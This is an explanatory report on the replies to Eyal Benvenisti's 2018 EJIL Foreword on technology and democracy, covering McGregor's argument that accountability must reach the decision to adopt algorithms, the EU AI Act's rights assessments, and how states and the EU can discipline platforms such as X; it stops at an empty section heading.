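# Responses to Eyal Benvenisti's 2018 EJIL Foreword on Technology and Democracy

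## What Benvenisti argued in 2018 and how the journal arranged the replies

Eyal Benvenisti's *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology*, the 2018 Foreword of the *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL), is a long article on how new technology affects the law that holds international institutions to account. Two scholars replied later in the same volume, and Benvenisti answered them.

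At the time, Benvenisti held the Whewell chair of international law at the University of Cambridge and posts at Tel Aviv University and New York University. *Eyal Benvenisti*, a profile on Just Security, a US website about law and national security, lists books on military occupation and on the role of national and international courts, and an earlier book on the Foreword's subject.

A Foreword in EJIL is a full article. The journal prints one a year, in its first issue, to give a distinguished scholar room for more extensive analysis or theory than an ordinary article allows, according to EJIL's *Interview with Robert Howse*, who wrote the 2016 Foreword. The year's last issue then opens with the Afterwords, which are short replies to the Foreword. *In This Issue*, a post on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, calls this order customary. It introduces five Afterwords to a Foreword by Susan Marks,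 whereas Benvenisti's Foreword drew two.

The Foreword fills pages 9 to 82 of the first issue of 2018. The issue is dated February, but *New Issue* (2018), a notice on an international law blog, announced it only on 8 May. In the fourth issue, the *European Journal of International Law* (2018) grouped the responses under the heading "Eyal Benvenisti and his Critics". Casini (2018), in *Googling Democracy?*, comes first and pays particular attention to fake news and disinformation. McGregor (2018), in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, then objects that accountability must cover the decision to adopt an algorithm as well as its performance. Benvenisti's four-page Rejoinder, "Toward Algorithmic Checks and Balances", closes the exchange. The three pieces together take up twenty pages, against seventy-four for the Foreword, so each critic could address only a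 few of its arguments. The copyright line on McGregor's Afterword is dated 2019, which suggests that readers got the replies some months after the date on the issue.

### Global bodies and the law that governs them

A global body is an institution, public or private, whose decisions bind or shape people across borders. Examples include the United Nations Security Council and the informal and private standard-setters that Benvenisti (2014) examined alongside it in *The Law of Global Governance*. Kingsbury (2006), in *A New Jus Gentium*, cites the Forest Stewardship Council, a private organization that writes detailed criteria for sustainable forestry and for certifying forest products. A timber company that wants the certificate has to meet those criteria even if no legislature has enacted them.

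The law of global governance is the set of legal rules on how global bodies use their power. Global administrative law is the part that borrows duties from domestic administrative law, which citizens rely on against a ministry or a licensing office. Kingsbury describes the similar demands that people make of global bodies: transparency, consultation, participation, reasoned decisions and some mechanism of review. McGregor also finds these principles in international human rights law and in the rule of law more generally, so a failure of global administrative law would not be confined to that field.

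The duty to consult before making a rule shows how this works. Suppose the Forest Stewardship Council wanted to tighten its criteria on felling near rivers. Under a notice-and-comment procedure, it would first publish a draft. Foresters, sawmills and people living downstream could then object within a set period, and the council would have to consider their objections before settling the text. If it also had a duty to give reasons, it would have to explain why it rejected an objection, and a reviewing body could test the explanation. Each step conveys information from one party to another. Benvenisti calls this two-way exchange between a decision-maker and the people affected "bidirectional communication", and his argument depends on it.

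### From trust to accountability

Benvenisti's Foreword begins with the decades after the Second World War, when, in his account, the law rested on "irrefutable trust" in international organizations. Its makers assumed that legal discipline and judicial review were unnecessary and would even damage the organizations' chances of success. The law therefore insulated them from internal and external scrutiny and absolved them of any inherent legal obligations. The United Nations' immunity from suit in national courts is a familiar example. Such insulation had a practical justification, since an organization that had to answer to the courts of every member state could receive contradictory orders. Benvenisti holds that the insulation persists to a degree today.

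Benvenisti writes that lawyers came to accept the need for legal control of international organizations gradually, and only well after the end of the Cold War. Since the mid-1990s, scholars have looked for the conditions under which people could trust global bodies again, and have found most of their answers in domestic public law precepts that stress accountability through communication with those affected. Benvenisti calls the resulting expectation, that global bodies explain and answer for their decisions, a "culture of accountability". He writes that this culture "may have taken root", but that its legal tools are still taking shape and lawyers often contest them.

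Benvenisti had been one of the advocates of those tools. In describing his 2014 book, the publisher refers to an emerging web of global norms and a growing convergence of expectations about participation, impartial decision-makers and accountable decisions, which he traced through judicial practice. Four years later he was asking whether the premise behind those tools still held. His doubt came from inside the field, which may be partly why the replies mostly accept his diagnosis and argue about how to proceed.

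Communication matters so much because the usual democratic controls are missing. People sanctioned by a Security Council committee cannot vote it out of office, but they can hope to learn the grounds for the sanctions, reply to them and get an answer. This exchange is useful only if they know what is going on and can form a view of it, and if the decision-maker might still change course. Benvenisti sees new technology interfering on both sides of this exchange.

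### Machines that take data and voters who have become users

The first interference is with the decision-maker. In the Foreword, Benvenisti describes new modes of governance in which machines decide using raw data instead of an exchange with the people concerned. A program that screens applications for assistance might use dates, locations, payments and the outcomes of earlier cases. These data may well describe the applicant, but they do not include the applicant's argument unless somebody has built a way to submit it. Greater transparency helps only to a point, because an applicant who learns which factors the program weighed still has nobody to persuade.

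The second interference is with the public. According to Benvenisti, the accountability school was founded on the premise that "the more communication, the better". That premise resembles the old liberal image of a marketplace of ideas, in which sound views win out if everybody can speak and listen. But "voters-turned-users", as he calls them, now get their information from fragmented, private marketplaces that others manipulate for economic and political gain. More communication through these marketplaces can leave people worse informed. It can also undermine the procedures described above. If a global body invites comments on a draft rule and receives ten thousand angry replies, it can learn little from that number about what the affected people want when an interested company or government planted the story that prompted the replies.

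These problems are quite different, although both involve algorithms. In the first, a global body has changed how it makes decisions, and the people it governs can at least complain to it. In the second, the problem comes from a platform, a privately owned online service such as a search engine or social network that selects what its users see. The platform may never have claimed to govern anyone. Benvenisti can treat the two in one article because he counts private bodies among those that govern. In McGregor's reading, he likewise traces the threat to accountability to both the power of global technology companies and the nature of the technologies.

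In his abstract, Benvenisti describes the existing tools as "ill-equipped". McGregor quotes a stronger word from the body of the article, where he says they may become "redundant". A lawyer would try to adapt or supplement an ill-equipped tool but would have no reason to keep a redundant one. The milder word fits the rest of the argument better, because Benvenisti ends by giving law more to do.

Benvenisti concludes in the Foreword that the law of global governance can no longer confine itself to the accountability of global bodies. It must also protect human dignity and "the very viability of the democratic state". This adds a different kind of task, because duties to publish, consult and explain concern procedure. A body can fulfil all of them and still make a decision that degrades people or damages democracy.

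Benvenisti's premises do not fully support his conclusion on their own. If communicative duties fail against machines and manipulated information markets, that is a reason to look for other kinds of duty, but not yet a reason to put those duties into the law of global governance, when national constitutions already protect dignity and national parliaments already regulate elections. To justify that further step, Benvenisti points to the growing influence of global bodies, public and private, on daily life and on the shape of political communities. That seems the right place to look. If the institution that shapes a country's public debate operates across borders, the country's own law will reach only some of what it does. A critic could still accept Benvenisti's whole account of the problem and prefer to strengthen national law.

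### Dignity and discretion

Two of Benvenisti's objections to algorithms recur in the replies, and McGregor sets out both. The first concerns dignity. The algorithms he has in mind work by correlation, and their outputs hold for groups or populations but do not establish anything about a particular member. Benvenisti describes this as sorting individuals into groups by predetermined factors, which amounts to the "stereotyped objectifying of human beings". He contrasts it with an understanding of dignity that requires that "the law must treat each individual as being unique" (p. 54, quoted by McGregor).

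In an invented example, an aid agency checks claims for fraud and finds that 20 in every 1,000 past claims were false. Among claimants with a certain combination of age, district and type of phone, the figure was 80 in 1,000. A program trained on these records would rate a new claimant who fits that profile as four times as likely as average to be cheating. That is correct for the group, but 920 in every 1,000 people in it told the truth, and the calculation doesn't show whether the new claimant is one of them.

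The objection is strongest where a classification stands in for a judgment about someone's conduct or character, as it does for the claimant under suspicion. It cannot apply to all classification, because law sorts people into groups all the time. A pension age does this, and few pensioners feel insulted by it. Human officials also stereotype, and a program that considers hundreds of facts could come closer to the individual case than a tired clerk with a checklist. More data would narrow the group, perhaps a great deal, but the program would still judge the claimant by a profile and leave out the claimant's own account of what happened.

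The second objection concerns discretion, which is a decision-maker's power and duty to weigh the particular case with an open mind. According to McGregor, Benvenisti regards discretion as a central feature of global administrative law and argues that using algorithms distorts the duty to exercise it. Domestic law also recognizes the idea. In English law, for example, a public authority may adopt a general policy for deciding applications as long as it remains willing to consider an exception. An official with such discretion at the imaginary aid agency could consider the claimant's explanation that the phone was borrowed. The program uses factors that were set before the claimant arrived, so if none of them records who owns the phone, the explanation can't affect the decision.

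"Distort" is more accurate here than "abolish", because an institution can keep an official in charge and use the program only to advise. The official then has the legal power to disagree with the score, but may not often do so. McGregor goes further than Benvenisti. She argues that an institution that adopts such a program has already chosen how much discretion to keep, and that this choice itself needs scrutiny.

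### The correction to page 76

A correction to the Foreword shows that Benvenisti did not despair of law, even though he wrote about machines and platforms that escape the tools of accountability. The *European Journal of International Law* (2018) printed the erratum on page 671 of its May issue, replacing two sentences in the last paragraph of page 76, and also corrected the online article.

In the corrected text, Benvenisti relies first on the Tallinn Manuals of 2013 and 2017, in which groups of experts set out how international law applies to cyber warfare and to cyber operations more broadly. He follows them in writing that cyberspace lies in infrastructure on the territory of states, "neither in outer space nor in an imaginary fifth dimension", and that the people who operate this infrastructure are subject to state authority and responsibility. He then quotes Martha Finnemore and Duncan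 Hollis, who had written on cybersecurity norms: "States can and do control cyberspace when it suits them", often "with a heavy hand".

The first of these sentences is about jurisdiction, meaning a state's legal authority over places and people. Cables, data centres and the staff who run them are all in physical places, and the state in each place can give orders there. The second is about practice, since states already give such orders. Together, the sentences show that being online does not put a service beyond a state's reach. The state therefore has two roles in Benvenisti's larger argument. He wants the law to protect the democratic state, and states are also the ones with the physical means of enforcing that law.

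The quotation from Finnemore and Hollis is only partly reassuring, because states exert control "when it suits them", and a government that benefits from manipulated news may choose not to. A government can also use its control to censor. Control over territory also gives some states more power than others. A state that hosts a platform's headquarters and servers can make demands about how the service works. A small state whose voters depend on the same service from abroad can block it, but it will usually have much less say over how the platform ranks the news.

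## McGregor's objection that accountability must cover the decision to adopt an algorithm

Lorna McGregor, a professor of international human rights law at the University of Essex, accepts most of Benvenisti's account of how algorithms affect decisions. But she objects in her Afterword that most work on accountability starts once an algorithm is in place, and so overlooks the decision to adopt it.

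McGregor has in mind the literature on "algorithmic accountability", in which scholars look for ways to make algorithms transparent and explainable so that somebody can answer for the harm they cause. She considers this work necessary, but it takes the technology as given and adapts the principles of accountability to it. Lawyers therefore ask how to fit discretion around a program that is already there, and lose sight of what she calls the governance choice, an institution's decision to bring a technology into its work, as distinct from how the technology performs. A public body that changes its established way of working would normally have to justify the change in public. When the change comes as software, people tend to see it as a new tool for the same job and may never demand a justification.

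McGregor wants the decision to adopt an algorithm to be transparent, open to consultation and subject to review. Suppose a licensing board chose to stop hearing applicants and decide every case from a table of points. Applicants would protest, and a court might well ask the board for its reasons. If the board instead bought a program that scored applicants on the same points, the procurement office could treat the purchase as a question of price and data security, even though applicants would still lose their hearing.

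### Humans in the loop and on the loop

Institutions often answer worries about lost discretion by saying that a human is still involved, either "in the loop" or "on the loop". In the first case, an official makes the decision and the algorithm supplies a piece of evidence. In the second, the algorithm makes the decision and an official reviews it. Both arrangements leave room for discretion in principle, but McGregor doubts that much remains in practice.

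An official in the loop may defer to a calculation that looks scientific. McGregor expects this to happen more as the stakes rise, and gives the example of a parole board that sees a high risk score for someone convicted of a serious crime. If the board releases the prisoner anyway, it will probably have to explain why it went against the score.

A prisoner's risk score depends on which facts the program records. Suppose a program compares each prisoner with 200 people released in earlier years who had the same age, offence and criminal record. Of those 200, 120 reoffended within two years, so the program gives every prisoner with this profile a risk of 60 per cent. Suppose also that 50 of the 200 had completed treatment for an addiction. Ten of those 50 reoffended (20 per cent), compared with 110 of the other 150 (about 73 per cent). A prisoner who has completed treatment belongs to both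 the full group, with a rate of 60 per cent, and the treated group, with a rate of 20 per cent. If the program does not record treatment, the board sees only the 60 per cent figure.

Adding the field would help, but ten of the 50 treated prisoners still reoffended. Whether this prisoner reoffends may depend on something nobody recorded, such as a brother's offer of work in another town. A parole board can hear evidence about that offer and decide how much it counts.

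The board has little incentive to use that freedom. If it releases a prisoner with a high score who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake. If it keeps all 200 people in prison, it detains 80 who would not have reoffended, but nobody can identify them.

McGregor points out that when a human is on the loop, much depends on the terms of the review. A reviewer asked to catch clear unfairness or discrimination might notice that the program had used the wrong conviction, but would have no occasion to hear about the brother. She thinks reviewers are unlikely to exercise discretion regularly unless they can examine the facts and evidence afresh. Rehearing every case in full would restore that discretion, but it would also take up much of the time the program was supposed to save.

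McGregor argues this from incentives and offers no figures on how often officials defer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives her some support. He surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded from the available evidence that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He worries that the policies then make faulty tools look legitimate. His remedy is also close to McGregor's. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and would need public review and approval before adopting it.

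### Refugees, police officers and nurses

Only one of McGregor's main examples concerns a global body, the UN refugee agency. The example is the agency's move to biometric registration, which identifies people by bodily features such as fingerprints. McGregor takes it from the legal scholar Fleur Johns, who compared biometric registration with two guides from the 1990s on deciding who is a refugee. The guides allowed for computers, but only in limited roles within a process that Johns calls "complex, creative and intensely human". In McGregor's account, biometric registration radically alters that process. Johns also warns that people may reject an exercise of international authority if they cannot understand it or recognize the grounds for it. Sullivan, in *"Taking on the Technicalities" of International Law*, a response to Johns, values her work for its attention to mundane practices that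 mainstream legal scholars disregard.

A fingerprint identifies a person but doesn't show whether that person has good reason to fear persecution, so the example is less directly relevant to discretion than parole is. It fits McGregor's broader point better, since an agency can change how it treats the people in its care through a technical decision about registration and may never have to defend the change as policy.

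McGregor's policing example most clearly separates accountability for an algorithm from accountability for the decision to adopt it. Critics of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime and guide officers, have concentrated on privacy, discrimination and profiling. McGregor asks how it changes police work itself. Officers may come to follow instructions on their tablets, which she calls "tablet policing", and engage less with the public or draw less on their own experience. This could harm community policing and public trust. An auditor could find the software accurate and unbiased and still miss this harm, because it comes from the policy of having officers work this way. McGregor adds that many public organizations face budget cuts, so they may pay for new technology by reducing some other part of their mandate.

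McGregor doesn't assume that every adoption is harmful. In a 2018 report, Future Advocacy, a think tank, and the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, suggested that automation could take over routine administration and give healthcare staff more time with patients. Used this way, the technology assists staff without displacing them and may even restore a way of working they prefer. But the two organisations also said that health systems might need fewer practitioners as more tasks became automatable, so a hospital that bought the software to give its nurses more time could later employ fewer of them. McGregor therefore wants institutions to consider how a technology may alter their later choices, as well as its immediate effects.

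### Points of friction

McGregor calls for "points of friction" before an institution adopts a technology, meaning ways for others to test the institution's approach and assumptions, raise alternatives and have the institution address them. In her view, these often exist after the institution has decided to use a technology, when the remaining questions are how it operates and how to reduce its risks. She thinks they are missing when the institution makes that decision, although this is where the culture of accountability has some of its greatest potential for "bite".

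Arguing early also has practical advantages. Before an agency signs a contract, it can compare the program with hiring more staff or changing nothing. Two years later, it has spent the money, moved the staff elsewhere and perhaps forgotten how the old procedure worked, so anyone who objects is asking it to dismantle a system it depends on.

An early check on the parole board might begin with a published proposal explaining what was wrong with the present hearings and how risk scores would improve them. Prisoners, victims and the board's own members could respond, and the board would have to answer them. A reviewer could then ask whether the loss of discretion was acceptable, which is a different question from whether the scores were accurate.

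McGregor's criticism of Benvenisti is fairly mild. She credits him with bringing dignity and discretion into a debate about transparency, and with documenting the role of technology in governance. She directs most of her complaint at the wider literature, and even her remedy is Benvenisti's own bidirectional communication, applied at an earlier stage. Applying it earlier does weaken his suggestion that the tools of accountability may become redundant, because prisoners and their lawyers can still argue with the institution that proposes to use a program, even though a prisoner may be unable to argue with the program itself.

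They would be arguing about a policy, though, while Benvenisti is concerned with the individual. A prisoner whose case comes up five years after the consultation took no part in it but is still subject to the score. Consultation also works badly if the people consulted have formed their views from manipulated information, which is the other main problem Benvenisti identifies. McGregor says that a full framework must address the power of technology companies, but she leaves that task to others in her Afterword.

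The algorithmic checks and balances named in the title of Benvenisti's Rejoinder would meet McGregor's objection only if someone could use them to stop an institution from adopting an algorithm. A check inside a running program operates only after the institution has adopted it.

### A fuller framework in human rights law

McGregor's seven-page Afterword does not set out a standard for reviewers to judge governance choices, but a longer article with two Essex colleagues does. In *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability*, McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019) argue that human rights law already defines harm and assigns duties at each stage of an algorithm's life, from conception to deployment. They cite the Foreword on the gap between group results and individuals, which they say remains however large or good the dataset is.

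McGregor and her co-authors rely mainly on impact assessments, which are studies of how a system may affect people's rights. Developers would carry one out during design, when they could still change or abandon the system, and those who use the system would continue the work after deployment. Assessments have usually concentrated on privacy and discrimination, but McGregor and her co-authors want them to cover every human right. A buyer would have to do its own assessment rather than rely on the seller's. If a police force bought a tool for selecting people for rehabilitation and then wanted to use it for bail, it would have to assess the tool again. They also want independent oversight, and suggest that an oversight body could help determine whether an institution may use an algorithm in a given context at all.

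They would rule out an institution's use of an algorithm if the purpose or effect is unlawful discrimination. They would also rule out leaving a sentencing, bail or parole decision to an algorithm alone, because the ban on arbitrary detention requires reasons specific to the person detained. They reject the defence that nobody could have predicted what a complex system would do, because an institution that knowingly deploys an unpredictable algorithm has made a choice and may bear a heavier responsibility for it.

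McGregor and colleagues test these ideas on *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had used a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose owner would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court held that a score could inform a sentence but could not determine it. It also required warnings about the program, including that no study had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. Although the ruling on its face satisfies the rule against decisions by algorithm alone, McGregor and colleagues find its safeguards weak because Loomis could dispute the data about himself and the resulting score but could not examine how the program calculated that score. The warnings may lead a judge to give the score less weight, but the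 judge has no clear way to work out how much less.

The framework is firmer than the Afterword because human rights law places binding duties on states, though businesses, as the authors acknowledge, face only expectations. It is also narrower in one respect, since a test based on rights won't catch every change that worried McGregor in 2018. For example, introducing tablet policing might make a police force worse without violating anyone's rights.

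### The European Union's impact assessment

European law now contains a duty that resembles McGregor's proposal. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of "high-risk" AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the list includes systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The duty also covers some lenders and insurers.

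As of December 2026, the duty has been enacted but does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July regulation amending the Act, states that late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states made compliance harder than expected. It moved the starting date for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

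Campaigners had feared that the amendments would remove the assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital and human rights groups that opposed the whole package, welcomed the decision to keep it. Institutions may now cross-refer to their assessments under data protection law if they still meet the requirements of Article 27. EDRi fears that some will present the data protection paperwork as sufficient, although it often deals mainly with data security. The groups also point out that a system already on the market before December 2027 may avoid the full obligations unless it is substantially modified, though public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The delay therefore gives institutions a reason to adopt systems early, before anyone has to examine the decision to do so.

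Article 27 rightly requires the assessment before use, but the assessment mostly covers the risks of use. An institution must describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what harm they may suffer. It must also describe its arrangements for human oversight, the safeguard that McGregor distrusts, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It does not have to show that it needs the system or that it considered doing without one. The Act's preamble suggests that institutions could involve affected groups, but Article 27 does not require them to. They must send the results to a supervisory authority but don't need its approval to go ahead. An honest assessment might still lead an institution to drop the plan, but the article does not require it to defend its choice in public.

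The Act settles a few choices in advance by banning certain practices. One ban covers systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime, which comes close to the limit McGregor and her co-authors would set. Outside the bans, an institution can adopt a high-risk system as long as it follows the rules for using it.

Even this partial duty would probably do little for refugees who register with the UN agency in McGregor's example. The agency has the immunities of the United Nations and does much of its work outside Europe. Any obligation to consult refugees before changing how it registers them would have to come from its own rules or from the law of global governance.

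## Whether global governance law can discipline private platforms

McGregor's approach works best for an institution with a public mandate. A refugee agency exists to protect refugees, so a reviewer can ask whether a new program helps protect them. A social network exists mainly to make money for its owners, and a recommendation system that keeps people scrolling serves that aim. Asking whether a system serves its institution's mandate therefore does little to constrain the companies whose power worried Benvenisti.

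Casini's Afterword discusses platform companies in connection with disinformation, which he calls "probably one of the most harmful contemporary threats against democracy". Its other subject is what he calls the "multi-fold dimensions" of global administrative law. This law can address disinformation on a platform only if one of its dimensions extends to the company that runs the platform, or to a government that can control the company.

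Scholars of global governance law already study formal international organizations, networks of national regulators, national agencies that carry out global schemes, and private standard-setters. A platform most resembles a private standard-setter, but only loosely. The Forest Stewardship Council wants timber companies to adopt its criteria, so it has to publish them and has some reason to listen to those who might refuse. A social network doesn't need anyone to adopt its ranking of posts, because any change it makes to the ranking applies to every user's feed.

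*Democracies and (Private) Global Powers*, an article on the largest US digital companies, describes the history behind this mismatch. It says that states responded to economic globalization by setting up around 2,000 global regulatory regimes, which left a balance between states and supranational bodies, and that the digital companies are now powers alongside both.

One response is to adapt global governance law to private platforms. In *Re-Constituting Global Cyber-Law*, a short paper for a colloquium on the "International Law of Google", Streinz (2018) built on global administrative law to propose rules and practices for those with "significant decision-making power" over the internet. On that approach, the rules would apply to whoever holds the power, whether a ministry or a company. Streinz described some of his claims as "rather bold". Such power is a good reason to impose duties on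 a company, but someone with authority still has to impose them.

### How a recommendation system can harm a democracy

A duty must also specify what it protects, and Neli Frost's *Going "Global" on Big Tech Regulation* (2024) sets out in detail what the law should protect. Frost, who thanks Benvenisti among others for comments, starts from *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 US Supreme Court case. The plaintiffs argued that a company should be liable when its content recommendations have tragic results. Google relied on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for much of what their users post. The Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

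Frost thinks the problem is broader than the case suggests. The case concerned a disastrous match, such as terrorist content shown to somebody prone to radicalization. Frost is more concerned with what happens when the system works as intended. The company collects data about a user and predicts which posts and people will hold that user's attention. The user's reactions supply more data, and advertisers pay for the attention. Over time, the system may sort people into groups that rarely see opposing views. A false story is harder to correct in such a group, partly because the people who would dispute it never see it, and partly because its readers already tend to believe and share what fits their opinions.

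Frost describes the resulting harm as a deficit of "political voice", by which she means people's ability to get meaningful information and participate effectively in public debate, both with other members of their community and with decision-makers. This differs from freedom of speech. A tenant may be free to post any complaint about rents but never come across the thousands of other tenants with the same complaint, so they don't organize and the city council doesn't hear from them. Benvenisti's bidirectional communication mainly concerns the exchange between the council and the tenants, while Frost's concept also covers the conversation tenants need to have with each other before they can say anything useful to the council.

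Frost accepts that the precise effects of personalization are hard to determine or quantify, and hedges the claims about fragmentation accordingly. This uncertainty doesn't make the concern unreasonable, but it makes a legal duty harder to write, because a company can dispute whether its system caused any harm.

### What an enforceable check would need

The algorithmic checks and balances in Benvenisti's Rejoinder can restrain a platform only if someone owes a duty and someone else can claim it. The claimant or a regulator must then obtain evidence of a breach, and some authority must be able to punish it. The analysis below, which applies these steps to a single feed, is this report's own.

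The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) shows users a selection of posts, including some from accounts they don't follow. Suppose that X changes how the feed ranks posts three weeks before a national election, and that false stories about electoral fraud then appear more often.

It is hard to find a duty under international law that X has breached, since human rights law binds states but not companies. X's terms of service are a contract, but X wrote them and can change them. A new treaty could fill the gap, and *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* suggests, as one option, a treaty that would place data privacy obligations directly on AI companies. It answers the objection that international law is centred on states by noting that data protection law already applies some human rights obligations to private actors, "even if poorly", and that powerful corporations were present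 at the origins of international law.

The great trading companies of the seventeenth century are a weaker precedent for disciplining platforms through global governance law than they first appear. They made treaties and waged war, but under charters from states. Their history shows that a company can exercise powers internationally, but it is less useful as evidence that a treaty can make a company obey without a state's backing. Data protection is a better precedent, although it also depends on national and European authorities for enforcement.

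Even if the duty existed, it is unclear who could claim it. Suppose "For You" shows each user 200 posts a day, and the change raises the false fraud stories among them from one to three. No single user has much to complain about, and some will agree with the stories. But across five million users, the change adds ten million showings a day. The harm is to the electorate, and a court that requires each claimant to prove a personal injury might dismiss every case. Frost makes the related criticism that laws built on individual data rights can miss harm to society as a whole. A workable duty would therefore need a claimant who can act for the public, such as a regulator or an election commission.

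That claimant would then need evidence, most of which X holds. X knows how it ranked posts before and after the change, what its own experiments found and how many people saw each story. An outsider can set up test accounts, but those accounts lack the years of clicks that shape a real person's feed. Publishing the code doesn't solve this. Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023 but held back the training data and the weights, the numbers its models had learned from that data. A reader of the code could see which kinds of signal the system used but could not reproduce anybody's feed. An investigator needs the power to demand internal documents, stop the company from deleting them and question its engineers.

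States have their clearest advantage over global bodies in imposing sanctions. No global body can fine X, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states. A state can fine the company or block the service, and Brazil's Supreme Court did both in 2024. It ordered internet providers to block X in August, after X defied orders to remove accounts and failed to name a legal representative in the country. The court lifted the block in October, once X had complied and paid its fines. The sanctions worked, but for more than a month Brazilians could not lawfully use a service on which many of them discussed politics. Brazil is also a large market, and a company might leave a small one rather than comply.

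### Making states answer for platforms

States control the infrastructure of the internet, as Benvenisti stresses in the corrected passage of the Foreword. This is the best argument that law can discipline platforms, but it does not explain why a state would use that control to benefit voters in another country.

Frost proposes that states owe a duty of due diligence, which she takes from international environmental law. Under that law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm across the border. If a factory poisons a shared river, the upstream state is at fault only if it failed to act as a careful government would have, for example by never assessing the risk or by not enforcing its own pollution rules. Frost would apply the same structure to recommendation systems. Democracies would develop shared standards, and each would apply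 them through its own institutions.

Frost's framework avoids the objection that international law does not bind companies, because it places the duty on states, which international law does bind. Frost also argues that the subject suits international law because one platform can weaken political voice in many democracies at once, and because people increasingly need information from abroad to judge decisions that affect them. She calls the framework "no cure-all".

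The analogy with pollution is limited because a laboratory can compare the mercury in a river with a safe level, while nobody has agreed on a safe level of fragmentation in public debate. States could avoid part of this problem by defining reasonable care through procedure. A careful state would then make its companies test major ranking changes and share the results with other governments, though states would still have to agree on what to test for.

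The law of the United States, where the largest platforms have their headquarters, is a more serious obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. If the US government accepted a due diligence duty, which it might not want to do, the Constitution might therefore prevent it from carrying out part of that duty.

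If states don't cooperate, Frost expects one of three unattractive outcomes: the companies' own rules fill the gap, the rules of one dominant power fill it, or the internet divides into national networks.

Self-regulation has some advantages, since a company understands its own system and can change it overnight in every country. Facebook also set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, which gives a user whose post was removed some hope of a reasoned answer. But a ruling on one post does little about a ranking system that determines which of millions of posts people see. *Against Procedural Fetishism* warns that procedure can legitimize corporate power "under an illusion of control and neutrality", which applies whenever a company designs the procedure that is supposed to restrain it.

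A dominant regulator can at least compel companies to follow its rules. The rules of a large market can also spread to smaller ones, because a company often finds it cheaper to run one version of a product than several. This is called the "Brussels Effect" when the rules come from the European Union. Frost doubts that any single democracy could force the companies to change their business model. Frost also doubts that it should, because people elsewhere depend on the same service and had no part in making the rules.

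Dividing the internet would give each state more control over what its population sees. This would help governments that want to censor, and even a well-meaning government would cut its citizens off from people abroad. For instance, if farmers want to know how a dam in the next country will affect their water, they need to hear from the people who live beside it.

Frost argues persuasively that all three have defects, but they are not equally bad. A regional law that parliaments can amend and courts can review is much better than a company's private rules. It may also be a step towards cooperation, since states often find it easier to negotiate over a rule that one of them has already tried.

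### The European Union's fine against X

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 is the obvious candidate for such a rule. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to civic discourse and elections, and must pay for independent audits. They must also offer users a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission can demand documents and explanations of algorithms, and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. On paper, the Act therefore provides a duty on the company, a public claimant, access to evidence and a sanction, all of which international law lacked in the election example.

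The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents on its recommendation system and ordered it to preserve records of future changes until the end of the year. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision finding a breach of the Act.

The Commission found three breaches. X had misled users with its blue checkmark, because anyone could pay for the "verified" badge without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. Its public archive of advertisements omitted important information, such as who had paid for them. X had also obstructed researchers who were entitled to study its public data. The fine did not concern X's recommendation system, and the Commission extended its investigation of that system in January 2026. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February.

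All three breaches concern information that X was required to provide to others. In that respect, the case counts against Benvenisti's suggestion that the tools of accountability may become redundant, since disclosure duties proved enforceable against a very powerful company once a legislature had enacted them and attached a penalty. But these were also the easier duties to enforce. An official can open an advertising archive and see that a name is missing. To show that a ranking system damaged civic discourse, the Commission would have to prove an effect that Frost describes as hard to measure. Timing is also a problem, because the Commission took almost two years to decide the simpler points, while voters in the imaginary election go to the polls after three weeks.

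The case supports regional public law with effects abroad more than the law of global governance. The duty, the investigators, the penalty and the court that will review them all come from the EU. If X decided to check the identity of badge holders everywhere, users in Kenya would benefit, but they have no right under the Act to demand it. Frost therefore treats the EU's legislation as unilateral, regardless of its influence elsewhere.

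It has also met resistance from the companies' home state. In December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act. A shared international standard would have made it harder to present the rules as one power's interference in another's affairs, though the disagreement about free speech would have remained.

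The law of global governance may be more useful for disciplining the regulator than the platform. X could see the Commission's case against it, reply, receive reasons and go to court. Users outside the EU had no comparable right to be heard, although the decision may change the service they use. A regulator whose decisions shape public debate in other countries exercises the kind of cross-border power that Benvenisti wanted this law to govern. The Commission already has duties to consult and explain, so extending them to outsiders would be a smaller step than imposing them on X for the first time.

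## How later scholarship has used the Foreword

The special issue that makes the fullest later use of Benvenisti's Foreword builds on his proposal that international law treat large collections of data as a shared resource. The proposal would give outsiders a partial claim on platforms everywhere, whereas under EU law users outside Europe have no claim on the platform X. Other scholars cite the Foreword for its account of the problem or just list it as background. Those who reject his kind of approach object to a whole style of legal writing and do not single him out. A search of EJIL: Talk! found no post devoted to the Foreword, so its reception has to be traced through journals.

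### Data as a global commons

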